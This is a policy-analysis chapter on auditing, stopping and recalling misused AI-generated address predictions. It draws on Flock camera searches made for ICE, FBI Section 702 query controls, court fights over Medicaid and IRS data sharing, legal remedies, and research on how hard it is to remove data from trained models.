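Immigration officers need to see an address only once to find and arrest someone. Encryption, attestation and marks would all still let them see it, and a service that confirmed addresses would let them check their other leads. The agency that holds the list should therefore give them nothing from it. If a court orders that agency to answer about one named person, the only control left is a caveat attached to the answer. The agency should address the answer to the officer on the case, state that a model predicted the address and how often its predictions are right, and forbid onward sharing without permission. It should also ask that any warrant application repeat those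 words, though this will help only if a judge sees the application, and ICE officers can sign their own warrants for immigration arrests.

The tenant-screening firm sells what it reads, so it should get no flag in any form. Applicants can request a letter confirming the address they gave, and this letter could carry a digital signature that a landlord can check against a published key. That would protect the landlord from forgeries, and since nobody would need to contact the health agency, the agency would not learn who was looking for a flat. The letterhead should name the state, not the insurance programme, or the letter would reveal the applicant's connection to the programme, which the agency has been trying to keep private.

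## Checking how outputs are used: recorded reasons, logs and audits

The health agency's key server can ensure that only the four permitted clerks at the election office open a "probably moved" flag, but it can't show whether a clerk opened one to post a notice or to tell a friend where a former partner now lives. To find that out, someone has to record what each clerk did, and someone else has to read the record. Many systems therefore require users to enter a purpose code, which gives the reason for a search, before they can see the results.

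### What a log has to record

A reason is easy to invent, so a useful log also holds facts that an auditor can compare with other files. One line of the election office's log might look like this:

| Field | Example | What an auditor misses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | Clerk 3, personal login | Whom to ask about the search |
| For whom | The clerk's own office | Favours for other agencies |
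| Why | To decide whether to post a notice | Whether the agreement allows the use |
| Which case | Voter file 20417 | Any way to test the reason |
| What came back | One predicted address | What the clerk learned |
| What happened next | Notice posted on 4 May | Whether the clerk did what the reason implied |

The clerks' manager should read the log first, because a manager knows what work the office had that day. But a manager under pressure to shorten the voter roll may want to use the outputs in the same forbidden way as the clerks, which is one reason the health agency also gets a copy under the agreement. The agency cannot open the office's voter files, so an auditor who answers to neither body should compare some entries with those files. The public should get a version without names, because outsiders have often noticed misuse before the institutions did.

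### Local police searching for federal agents

The best-documented example is the network run by Flock Safety, whose cameras photograph every passing vehicle. Software reads the licence plate and notes the make and colour, so each sighting is a simple AI output. By the company's count, more than 5,000 police agencies use the system. Many let each other search their cameras. Officers must give a reason for each search, and every agency whose cameras it covers gets a record of it in a spreadsheet called a network audit.

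One nationwide search of Flock's camera network can reach thousands of agencies, so a single town's search log includes searches by officers across the country. In 2025 researchers obtained the log from Danville, Illinois, through a public records request and gave it to journalists. According to 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, it held more than 4,000 searches that state and local police had run at the request of federal agents, as an informal favour, or with a possible immigration focus. Officers had typed reasons such as "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO", which refers to ICE's deportation branch. ICE had no formal contract with Flock, although the company's timeline lists a two-month trial that spring for Homeland Security Investigations, which is part of ICE.

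The figure of 4,000 could be too high or too low. Some of the searches counted as possibly related to immigration may have had nothing to do with ICE, and nobody could count the searches officers ran as favours to ICE if they entered only "investigation" as the reason.

In Washington state, the University of Washington's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) found that at least eight local agencies had apparently chosen to share their license plate camera data with the Border Patrol. The Border Patrol also seemed to have access to the data of at least ten agencies that had not explicitly agreed. In a few cases, local police had run searches on behalf of federal immigration officers. Phil Neff, who coordinates the research, said in Kaste's *Some sanctuary states discover feds mining local license plate data* (2025) that the Border Patrol's stated reasons for searches were sometimes as vague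 as "investigation" or "targeting".

A Flock spokesperson told Kaste that the company had never turned on sharing that an agency had not chosen. NPR later corrected the story because Flock had admitted to at least one such case, in San Diego. The San Diego Police Department (2025) reported that an incorrect setting had let other California agencies include its cameras in 12,914 searches over about three weeks. The department discovered this after its annual report had left out the system's first weeks. Hoodline (2026) reports that at least six offices of four federal agencies searched a camera in Mountain View, California, between August and November 2024, and that the city acknowledged this in early 2026.

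In August 2025 Illinois's secretary of state, Alexi Giannoulias, announced that an audit had found that Flock gave Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois cameras, in breach of state law. Kaste reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to 20 police departments whose systems were open to agencies in other states. Nineteen changed their settings. The city of El Cajon argued that the law allowed it to share, and Bonta sued.

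These state checks mostly tested who had access, which an official can see on a settings page. They could not show whether a permitted user was searching on someone else's behalf.

### San Francisco's 299 searches

California law forbids police to share license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. During a routine audit in May 2026, San Francisco police found 299 searches of their cameras, made over about a year, that broke this rule. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that the searches came through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion centre that was allowed to search. The searchers were analysts from the Western States Information Network, which supports federal and out-of-state police. California Insider's *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* reports that they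 had access through the centre at night.

The police told Local News Matters that no search mentioned immigration and that neither ICE nor DHS was among the agencies that had requested searches. Each search came from an authorised account in California and gave a reason that raised no alarm, but the problem was who the results were for.

The police chief, Derrick Lew, could not tell the city's Police Commission what the outside agencies had learned from their queries. "We don't know of those queries what generated a real hit," he said, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026). He could have found this out from a log that recorded query results.

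Flock replied that no federal or out-of-state agency had direct access and that its system had not failed. Its spokesperson said the audit logs had let the police find the searches, and that "This is how accountability is designed to work." The spokesperson is partly right, since nobody would have found the searches without logs. But finding them took about a year, and each request also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies. San Francisco police told Mission Local (2026) that their city was the first to notice.

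### Would Flock's new controls have caught them?

Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026) dates the many controls Flock has added since the first reports. In June 2025 it began introducing filters that block a search if the stated reason mentions immigration or reproductive health care. The filters apply where state law requires them, and since November 2025 any agency can switch them on. In July 2025 Flock let administrators require a case number and replace typed reasons with a menu. Since December 2025 every search has required an offence type from the list police use for national crime statistics. Federal agencies can no longer use statewide or nationwide search, and any police agency can turn off all federal sharing with one switch.

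| Searches found | Keyword filter | Required offence type | What would expose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons such as "ICE", 2025 | Blocks them where it is on and officers are honest | Little effect | Reading the reasons |
| Vague reasons by the Border Patrol, Washington | No effect | Some effect, if the offence looks out of place | A list of who has access |
| 12,914 searches in San Diego | No effect | No effect | A check of the settings |
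| 299 searches in San Francisco | No effect | Probably none, if the requests concerned real crimes | A field for the requesting agency |

The controls work best when a federal agency searches the cameras itself. Turning off nationwide search for California, for example, addresses most of what happened in Mountain View. The controls are much less effective when someone else runs the search for the agency as a favour.

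Florida is a good test of the controls, because most of them were in place before its searches. The state's wildlife police have nearly 800 officers with immigration powers under a federal programme. In January 2026 they ran 38 searches for immigration reasons, each covering more than 5,000 agencies' networks, according to 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*. The requirement to give an offence type did not stop them. The officers gave honest reasons, and Florida law allows the searches. Flock says it blocks such searches where the law forbids them and otherwise leaves the choice to its customers, so a town in a state with no such law has to know about the filter and switch it on to block them.

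A case number is also a weak check, because it shows that a case exists but not that the case belongs to the person searching. The Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026) reports that, according to a Florida trooper who looks up drivers' habits for ICE, officers pull a case number and list a reason for each search.

Officers also learn from filters which words to avoid. In August 2026 the civil rights groups S.T.O.P. and LatinoJustice PRLDEF published *Flock Favors*, a study of police in New York. They found searches made for ICE with reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)" in Nassau County and three other places. They also thought that patterns in searches by the State Police, the state's intelligence centre and one town's police suggested more immigration searches under generic labels. The labelled searches are good evidence, but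 the rest is an inference by groups that campaign against the technology, and only the case files could confirm it. New York's ban on helping ICE with civil immigration cases took effect on the day the study was published, so their findings mostly describe earlier searches of the kind it was meant to stop. The groups point out that the attorney general can enforce the ban only against searches that officers document.

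Outsiders may soon see less of the network audits. In December 2025 Flock masked sensitive fields in them to keep public records requests from exposing officers and live investigations. The concern is legitimate, but the 4,000 searches came to light through such a request. 404 Media reports that authorities have also warned police to be "as vague as permissible" about their reasons for searching. Flock could protect officers and investigations while keeping searches open to scrutiny by giving an independent auditor the full entries and the public a shortened version.

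Some uses don't appear in the search log. Police can subscribe to lists of wanted vehicles and get an alert when a camera detects one. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) explains that only ICE adds entries to the "Immigration Violator" list. The alert goes to the local police, who may then call ICE. Nobody types a reason, so there is none to filter. The police in Sparks, Nevada, prohibit the use of their cameras for immigration enforcement but use this list.

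In August 2026 Flock went further and made audits mandatory, according to *Flock Safety mandates new audits for license-plate camera searches* (Minor, Rankin and Lauer, 2026). Audits do catch some misuse, so S.T.O.P.'s description of the new safeguards as a "crisis PR stunt" seems too harsh. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes Georgia agencies that checked their systems, and officers who lost their jobs or were arrested. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), compiled by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, lists more than 100 incidents of plate-reader abuse, including the stalking of romantic partners.

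A police chief has a strong reason to catch an officer who stalks someone, but much less reason to catch one who does ICE a favour the chief approves of. An agency's own audit also covers only its own officers. The town of Bluffton, South Carolina, has civilian audits and software that looks for unusual searches, but these do not cover the thousands of outside agencies that search its cameras, according to the campaign site DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026).

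### How many entries an auditor has to read

Most logs are too long to read in full, so auditors take a random sample. The chance that the sample reveals at least one misuse is:

P = 1 − (1 − r × d)ⁿ

Here r is the share of searches that are misuse, d is the share of misuse that a reviewer would recognise from the log entry, and n is the number of entries sampled. If 1 search in 1,000 is misuse and reviewers recognise all of it, a sample of 3,000 entries gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If reasons are so vague or false that reviewers recognise only a fifth of the misuse, recognisable misuse falls to 1 search in 5,000, and they need about 15,000 entries for the same chance.

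| Share of searches that are misuse | Entries needed if reviewers recognise all of it | Entries needed if they recognise a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

The bottom row shows San Francisco's figures. The 299 searches were 0.005% of the total, which implies about six million searches in the year. Even perfect reviewers would have had only a 14% chance of finding any of the 299 in a random sample of 3,000. Sorting the log by who searched, and asking whom they were working for, would have been far quicker.

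Finding no misuse in a sample is also weaker evidence if reviewers can't recognise all of it. If they find none in 3,000 entries and would have recognised every case, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If they would have recognised only a fifth of cases, the rate could be as high as 1 in 200, or 30,000 searches in a log of six million.

Helping reviewers recognise more of the misuse they see usually takes less work than having them read more entries. If reviewers pull the case file for each entry, and so recognise four-fifths of misuse, they need to read about 3,750 entries instead of 15,000. An auditor can estimate the share that reviewers recognise by adding invented examples of misuse to the sample and counting how many they catch. The formula assumes that every misuse is equally easy to spot, but some officers lie well, and a larger sample will not catch them if nothing in the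 log contradicts them.

### FBI searches of Section 702 data

If a log is short enough, the best solution is to read all of it. The US government says it does this for the FBI's searches for Americans in the foreigners' communications collected under Section 702. The data are records rather than AI outputs, but the example is useful because few agencies have revised their rules on recorded reasons as often as the FBI.

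The FBI may search the data only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) reports that reviewers noticed from about 2016 that more and more searches broke this rule. Many agents had misunderstood it. Others had run "batch jobs", which search for many names at once, so one mistake produced many violations. In 2018 the court that oversees the programme found that the FBI's practice broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment.

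From 2019 agents had to record why they were searching for an American, but they could choose from pre-filled reasons. Violations continued, and in 2021 the court questioned whether the pre-filled options worked. That autumn the FBI made agents write out the specific facts before they could see any results, and in 2023 it made them do so before running the search. It also changed its software so that searches left out Section 702 data unless the agent chose to include it. An April 2024 law requires a supervisor or attorney to approve each search for an American, except in emergencies, and the FBI allows only attorneys to give that approval. The law also bans most searches made only to find evidence of a crime, and the Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days.

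Flock has moved from typed reasons towards menus. A good form asks for both a menu choice, which auditors can sort and count, and written facts, which they can check.

The counts have fallen steeply. The 2022 figures below come from a government fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), and the rest come from the newest official report, ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

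| Year | Search terms about Americans that the FBI used |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The latest rise was about a third, though ODNI calls it slight. The compliance rate in the fact sheet is 98.9%, so roughly one in 90 reviewed searches broke a rule. The inspector general found that most violations after the 2024 law were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. But that review covered only one year, and the inspector general would not conclude that the FBI's problems were over.

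ODNI credits the fall to technical and policy controls and to agents' caution. This is plausible because the steepest drop came in the year the law took effect, but there are other explanations.

The way the FBI counts searches affects the figures in the table. It ran up to 3.4 million searches in 2021, but the table counts each search term once, however often agents used it. This change in method exaggerates the fall since 2021 but not since 2022. The method can also make the total too high, because the FBI counts all 50 names in a batch even if only one belongs to an American.

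Agents may also have become too cautious. FBI staff told the inspector general that approval requirements and the risk of discipline had made some agents unwilling to search at all, and several officials worried that the bureau could miss threats. A low number of searches may therefore reflect less misuse, less proper use, or both.

The most serious explanation is that some searches never entered the log. In August 2024 Justice Department lawyers learned that the FBI had a filter tool that let agents pick a person from a list of a foreign target's contacts and read that person's communications. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* explains that the FBI did not treat these as searches, so it did not count them, and agents probably did not record reasons or get approval. The Justice Department did not audit them and says it lacks the data to check them now. Nextgov/FCW's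 *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports that the FBI switched the tool off in early 2025, after the department decided that using it amounted to searching. The true totals for 2024 and 2025 are therefore unknown, and the 98.9% applies only to logged searches.

The problem may have continued. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the court renewed the programme in a ruling of 17 March 2026 but objected to tools that agencies had built to process the messages. The ruling is still secret. Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reported in September that the legal deadline for declassifying it had passed. EPIC sued to obtain the ruling on 24 November.

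Just Security argues that judges should approve these searches, which would also spare agents the fear of discipline because a judge would refuse a weak request. The old objection that warrants would overwhelm the courts is weaker when there are only a few thousand searches a year. But a warrant rule would not have caught the filter tool either, because the FBI did not regard using it as a search, so agents would not have asked a judge to approve it.

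### Signs of misuse in the election office's log

The election office's log will be short, so the health agency can read every line each month. For a longer log, an auditor should start with the entries most likely to be misuse:

- One-word reasons, such as "investigation". Some come from busy people, so the auditor should work out each user's share of them and ask the users with the highest shares to explain a few searches.
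- Requests on behalf of others. The field for the requester is empty, the account belongs to a body that serves other agencies, or the case number matches nothing in the searcher's own files.
- Bulk searches. One person opens hundreds of flags in a day, runs a batch of names under a single reason, or searches thousands of networks over a minor local offence.
- Repeated searches for one person with no open case, which may point to stalking.

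The agency should also check what happened to people, not only what clerks wrote. Each month it can ask the election office for the records of some flagged voters and look for changes that the agreement bans, such as a cancelled registration. This would catch misuse even if a clerk copied an address by hand or a tool left no log. Similarly, an auditor of Flock could take a list of drivers whom ICE had stopped and check whether local police had searched for their plates, or received an alert about them, in the days before.

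## Stopping and repairing misuse

If an audit shows that someone has misused the "probably moved" flags, the health agency has to stop the misuse, find out where the flags went and undo what people did with them. The best public record of such an attempt comes from a lawsuit over Medicaid data that the federal health department, HHS, gave to ICE. The files held ordinary records, but such files could easily include a state's predicted addresses, and ICE could use them to make scores and leads.

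### How ICE got the Medicaid files

From at least 2013, ICE's published policy was not to use Medicaid data for immigration enforcement. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of HHS that oversees Medicaid, told patients that it used their personal information only to run its health programmes. In June 2025 CMS began sending ICE the data anyway, and in July the two agencies signed an agreement. ICE gained access to the personal details of all 79 million enrolees, according to News4JAX's *Judge orders RFK Jr.'s health department to stop sharing Medicaid data* (2025). It mainly wanted the current addresses of people in the country unlawfully. They cannot enrol in federal Medicaid, but emergency Medicaid pays hospitals to treat some of them, and some states cover others with their own money, according to Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information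 with ICE, judge rules*.

After twenty states sued, Judge Vince Chhabria in August 2025 barred HHS from sharing their Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and barred DHS from using it, including any it already held. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) rested on fairly narrow grounds. Chhabria reasoned that several statutes seemed to let DHS obtain such data, but that the agencies had reversed a policy that patients, doctors and states relied on, without considering the harm to Medicaid or whether ICE could manage with addresses alone.

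The states succeeded partly because they could show harm to a programme they run. Law360 reported that the nonprofits that challenged HHS in New York over aid recipients' data could not show irreparable harm. The cases differ in other ways, but a producing institution may often be better placed to sue than the people in its files.

The agencies then wrote the explanations that Chhabria had found missing. ICE's memo gave "little to no weight" to the interests of people in the country unlawfully, since the law generally requires them to tell DHS where they live anyway. On 29 December the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued another order under the same title. Chhabria wrote that the agencies' documents were "hardly masterpieces", but that they justified sharing basic details. For Medicaid data from what were now 22 states, he drew this line:

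| Data | People not lawfully residing in the US | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth, Medicaid ID | CMS may share | CMS may not share |
| Anything else, such as medical records | CMS may not share | CMS may not share |

If CMS could not separate the permitted data from the rest, it could not share any of the data. DHS also could not use the forbidden data for immigration enforcement, even if it already had them.

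### A file that ICE could not fully delete

The earlier injunction lapsed on 5 January 2026. On 7 January CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, many more than the order allowed. A government lawyer later told the states that CMS had provided data on people listed as noncitizens in its national database. That category includes permanent residents, whose data the judge had called "off limits". Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens.

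The California Attorney General's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes the explanations the government gave over the next ten weeks. On 6 February its lawyers wrote that a green card or visa "is not completely determinative" of whether someone is in the country legally. On 20 February they wrote that ICE was still working out the "edge cases", that no system used by officers held the data, and that they had asked ICE to quarantine the file. On 13 March they said ICE could filter the file down to people with final deportation orders, and would do so outside its enforcement databases.

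The states replied that if ICE needed a filter, the file must contain records ICE should never have received. This was a good answer, because the order required CMS to sort the data before sending them. ICE then offered to delete what it had received since the December order. The states went back to court on 26 March anyway, partly because the offer did not cover data ICE had received before the order.

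The government had a point that separating people by immigration status is difficult. Status can change, and "not lawfully residing" is a legal judgment that a database field may not settle. But the order told CMS to send nothing if it could not separate them.

On 30 April the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data until Chhabria clarified the order (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). Chhabria warned that if the government "cannot be sufficiently careful then it can't use the information". In late May he paused the sharing after officials admitted that CMS had gone beyond the order.

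NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* describes the rest, which came out in July. While sharing data from states outside the lawsuit, CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the January file a second time. Alberto Briseno, a section chief at ICE's investigations branch, declared that staff had deleted the new copy and that nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later, a broader search found that six users still had the file from January. Briseno then knew of no other copies, but wrote that it was technically difficult to promise that ICE had found "every possible variation of the file".

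ICE had also sent the file to Palantir, which runs the ELITE map that officers use to find people. The states asked how officials had made sure that Palantir and other contractors purged it. Officials answered that staff had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat, and that the chat no longer contained it. A document that the states obtained through the lawsuit appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instruction, and that its employees use customers' data only to help the customers integrate and analyse it. Palantir's account is plausible, since the company had little reason to keep a file its client wanted deleted. But removing a file from a chat does not remove downloaded copies, and the document does not confirm that Palantir carried out the request.

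Meanwhile the Justice Department asked Chhabria to let ICE receive data on more noncitizens, potentially everyone without permanent status. The states objected that ICE should not get more data when it could not find the Medicaid records it already had. On 3 September Chhabria ruled that ICE may not have the data of people with valid, unexpired visas, as Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* reports. He also doubted that ICE should have data on people with Temporary Protected Status, whom the government lets stay because their home countries are unsafe, or on recipients of DACA, which shields people who came to the country as children. Eight months after CMS sent the file, the two sides had still not settled whose data it should have contained, and Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that Chhabria ordered them to agree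 on the injunction's proper scope.

The states learned most of this because they were enforcing a court order that forced officials to search and to declare what they had found. A health agency that has only an agreement with the recipient should write those duties into it.

### What deleting the file leaves behind

The government maintained that ICE had never loaded the January file into the databases its officers use. If so, deleting the file may have repaired most of the damage. Deletion would have repaired much less if software had already processed the file.

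Suppose the file had contained a predicted address from the health agency, and ICE had loaded it into ELITE. The tool would have given the address a confidence score. An officer might have visited, found a cousin of the enrolee at home and written a report about the cousin. Deleting the file would not remove the score or the report, or undo the visit. The report would also look like independent evidence that the family lived there, much as Boston's gang labels seemed to confirm one another.

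A recall therefore has to trace:

- exact copies, including those in email, chats, backups and contractors' computers
- altered copies, such as a filtered list or a spreadsheet with renamed columns
- single values that someone has typed into another record, such as an address on a voter's file
- new outputs, including scores, matches, lists of targets and summaries
- models that anyone has trained or adjusted with the data
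- actions, such as letters, visits, arrests, cancelled registrations and referrals to other agencies
- notes from those actions that now look like separate evidence

Exact copies are the easiest to find, because they have the same fingerprint as the original file, but a fingerprint search misses every altered copy. Searching for some of the names in the file can find altered copies too, but not a score if someone has removed the names.

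The recipient should trace which leads came from the file before deleting it, because this is hard to do once the file and its logs are gone. An auditor or court can hold one sealed copy for the tracing and destroy it afterwards.

### Bans on sharing and bans on use

A court can forbid the sender to share, the recipient to use, or both. The choice matters when the recipient already has the data. In the tax case, Law360's *DC Circ. Affirms Injunction Against IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that the appeals court upheld the order against the IRS in September. That order limits future disclosures, but ICE already had 47,289 addresses.

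In February 2026 a second judge, Indira Talwani in Massachusetts, ruled against ICE itself. FedScoop's *Federal judge blocks ICE from using IRS taxpayer data in enforcement* (2026) quotes her order, which barred officials from "inspecting, viewing, using, copying, distributing, relying on, or otherwise acting upon" the information. She also ordered ICE to give a copy of the ruling to the employee whose computer held the file, and to confirm within days that it had. This was sensible, because an order to a whole department may not reach the one person with the data.

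ICE had planned to tag the addresses as tax data for criminal investigations only. Talwani (2026), in *Memorandum & Order*, found that ICE's deportation branch did not seem "organizationally capable" of keeping criminal and civil uses apart. The same officers handle both, and she could not see how one of them could use an address for prosecution but ignore it for deportation. The tag would only control who could open the address, so an officer who had seen it in a criminal case would still know it when handling a deportation.

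Talwani also found that ICE had already misused the addresses. Its technical staff had compared them with ICE's own list of 1.2 million people and identified about 33,000 "updated addresses". She held that the comparison was an unlawful use because these staff were not working on any criminal case. ICE said it had done nothing further with the result. A recall can miss a list like this. If ICE had deleted the IRS file but kept the 33,000 updates, it would still have had most of what it wanted. A ban on relying on the information also covers the updates, but it works only if someone knows where they came from.

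The government appealed, and *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing* (Shaw, 2026) summarises its arguments. The government relied on the tax code's exception for names and addresses, and on the words "shall disclose", which it read as obliging the IRS to answer any valid request. It also argued that the community groups had no right to sue, because only people with final deportation orders were at risk and the groups' fears of mistaken identity were speculative. Under that argument, only people with final deportation orders could sue, and they are the least likely to do so because it would draw ICE's attention to them. Talwani had taken the risk of mistaken identity more seriously, noting that nearly half of Korean Americans share one of three surnames.

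The First Circuit heard the appeal on 7 October. According to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*, the judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading of the criminal exception could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns. Questions at a hearing do not always predict the ruling. If the court lifts Talwani's order, the D.C. order will still restrict new disclosures, but it gives the groups much less control over what ICE does with the data it has already received.

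### Who could claim $42.7 million

Section 7431 of the tax code lets a taxpayer sue the United States if a federal employee knowingly or negligently makes an unlawful disclosure of their information. The taxpayer gets $1,000 for each disclosure, or their actual losses if these are greater. Punitive damages are possible if the disclosure was wilful or grossly negligent. The IRS sent 42,695 addresses without properly checking the address ICE had supplied, so the minimum damages would total about $42.7 million.

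The government is unlikely to pay that much. Only the taxpayers themselves can claim, so the community groups in Massachusetts could not collect for their members. Each person has two years to claim after discovering the disclosure, but many may never find out, because the IRS generally has to notify them only if someone faces criminal charges or discipline over it. Some will have left the country, and others will not want to give a court their address. If one in twenty claimed, the total would be about $2.1 million. The government would also have a defence if the disclosure came from a good-faith mistake about what the law allows, and it would probably point to the February ruling that upheld the agreement.

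In the Massachusetts case, the government cited section 7431 as an alternative remedy, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent*. But $1,000 is poor compensation for a wrongful arrest, and ICE would still have the address.

People in the Medicaid file have even fewer remedies. HIPAA gives patients no right to sue. The Privacy Act protects only some of them, and those would have to prove both a financial loss and an intentional or wilful breach. If the health agency wants its enrolees to receive a fixed sum for each misused flag, it will need a state law or a contract that requires it.

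### Keeping evidence out of court

Courts sometimes refuse evidence that officials obtained unlawfully, and they can also refuse evidence derived from it. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1920, federal agents had illegally seized a lumber company's papers. A judge made them return the originals, but by then they had studied the contents and used what they learned to subpoena the same papers. The Supreme Court refused to allow this, and Justice Holmes wrote that evidence acquired in a forbidden way "shall not be used at all".

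The same rule would be ideal for an AI lead, but it has large exceptions. Prosecutors may use evidence that they also found through an independent source, or would have found anyway, and an officer with several databases can often claim one or the other. The rule mainly enforces the Constitution, and courts have mostly refused to exclude evidence just because officials broke the tax confidentiality law. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the rule generally does not apply in deportation hearings, though it left room for very serious violations. It also held that an unlawful arrest does not stop the government from proceeding against the person it arrested. So if a wrongly shared address leads ICE to someone, that person usually cannot get the case dismissed on that ground.

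### Criminal penalties

Wilfully disclosing tax information is a felony with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Charles Littlejohn, an IRS contractor who leaked the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people, received that sentence in 2024. Looking at tax records without authority is a lesser crime. The Privacy Act also has criminal penalties, but the maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine.

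These laws can deter an employee who sells a list or looks up a neighbour. They are much less useful against a policy, because officials who followed an approved agreement can say they believed it was lawful. The Justice Department, which defended the sharing in court, would also decide whether to prosecute.

### Orders to delete models

The FTC has gone further than most regulators in making companies delete what they built from misused data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the pictures and the models built from them. In 2023 the FTC acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell outside companies that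 had received them to do the same.

These orders remove the company's incentive to break the rules, train a model and then keep the model after deleting the data. The FTC could seek one against the tenant-screening firm if it trained a model on flags it had obtained deceptively. The FTC has no such power over ICE or a state election office. A judge could order a government agency to delete a model, but would first have to know that the model existed. This is one reason for the agreement to require approval before anyone trains on the flags.

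| Remedy | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on disclosure | The next transfer | Copies the recipient already has |
| Ban on use | Those copies, and decisions based on them | Leads that nobody can trace to the data |
| Damages | Part of a person's loss | The data, and people who never learn of the breach |
| Excluding evidence | Evidence in a criminal trial | Most deportation hearings |
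| Criminal penalties | People who knowingly broke the law | Honest mistakes and official policies |
| Deleting models | The model, and sometimes products made with it | Scores that other institutions already hold |

The health agency should usually ask for a ban on use first, because people can act on the data until the ban is in place. It can add the other remedies later.

### Why a trained model is hard to clean

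A company that has to remove some people's data may want to keep the rest of its model. The reliable method is to retrain the model without those data, which might take a few minutes for a small address model but months for a large language model.

Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method in 2019 that takes less computing. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines the models' answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which with 20 parts is about a twentieth of the work. But 20 records scattered at random would affect about 13 of the parts, and a few hundred would affect all of them. The developer must also have organised the training this way from the start.

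Most methods for language models instead adjust the finished model until it seems to have forgotten the data. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested such methods in 2024 by retraining the altered models on some of the deleted facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other deleted facts, which they could not have learned from the retraining, so most of the information was still in the models. In another 2024 study, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge meant to be removed. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models, a routine step that lets them run on cheaper computers. Newer methods may do better, but a regulator should not treat a model's failure to reproduce data as proof that the data was deleted.

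A. Feder Cooper and colleagues argued in 2024 that removing data from a model does not ensure that it will never produce similar content, because models generalise from the data that remain. Even if the health agency completely removed an enrolee from its training data, the model could still predict that enrolee's new address from their returned mail. To protect the enrolee, the agency would have to stop running the model on their records and recall the predictions it had already sent.

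### A recall drill for "probably moved"

The health agency can test its ability to recall its flags by practising on a few. It could send those few to the election office as encrypted packages, under the agreement described earlier.

1. Prepare. The agency picks 40 flags that clerks opened in the past month and tells only the office's manager. The manager hides five marked copies where real ones tend to end up, such as an email attachment, a chat and a backup.

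2. Stop. The agency withdraws the clerks' permission on its key server, and one clerk tries to open a flag to confirm that it fails. The agency also blocks its own staff from sending those flags again, because CMS sent ICE the same file twice.

3. Freeze. The office keeps everything for now and gives an independent auditor a sealed copy of the flags and logs.

4. Search twice. Two people look for copies separately, without comparing notes.

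5. Follow each flag. For all 40, the office states whether a clerk posted a notice, whether anyone changed the voter's record and who else saw the address.

6. Undo. Staff reverse any change they made because of a flag, and send a correction to everyone who received it.

7. Tell people. Staff draft a message to each enrolee and plan to give it by phone. A letter to a wrong prediction would tell a stranger that the enrolee has public health insurance.

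8. Delete, then check. The office deletes the copies, and someone searches again 30 days later in case a backup has restored them.

Searching twice lets the agency estimate how many copies both people missed. If the first person finds *a* copies, the second finds *b* and *c* of them are the same, the total is roughly:

N = a × b ÷ c

If the first searcher finds eight copies, the second finds six and four are the same, there are probably about 12 copies. Together they have found ten, so about two are still missing. The estimate assumes that all copies are equally easy to find and that the two people search independently. Neither will find a photograph on a clerk's phone, so the true number may well be higher. As a second check, if the searchers find only three of the five hidden copies, the agency should expect a real search to miss many copies too.

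The agency should set the pass mark before the drill. A reasonable one is that nobody can open the flags after an hour, the searchers find all five hidden copies within two days, and the office can account for every flag. If the office cannot say what happened to several of the 40 flags, the agency should go back to posting the notices itself.

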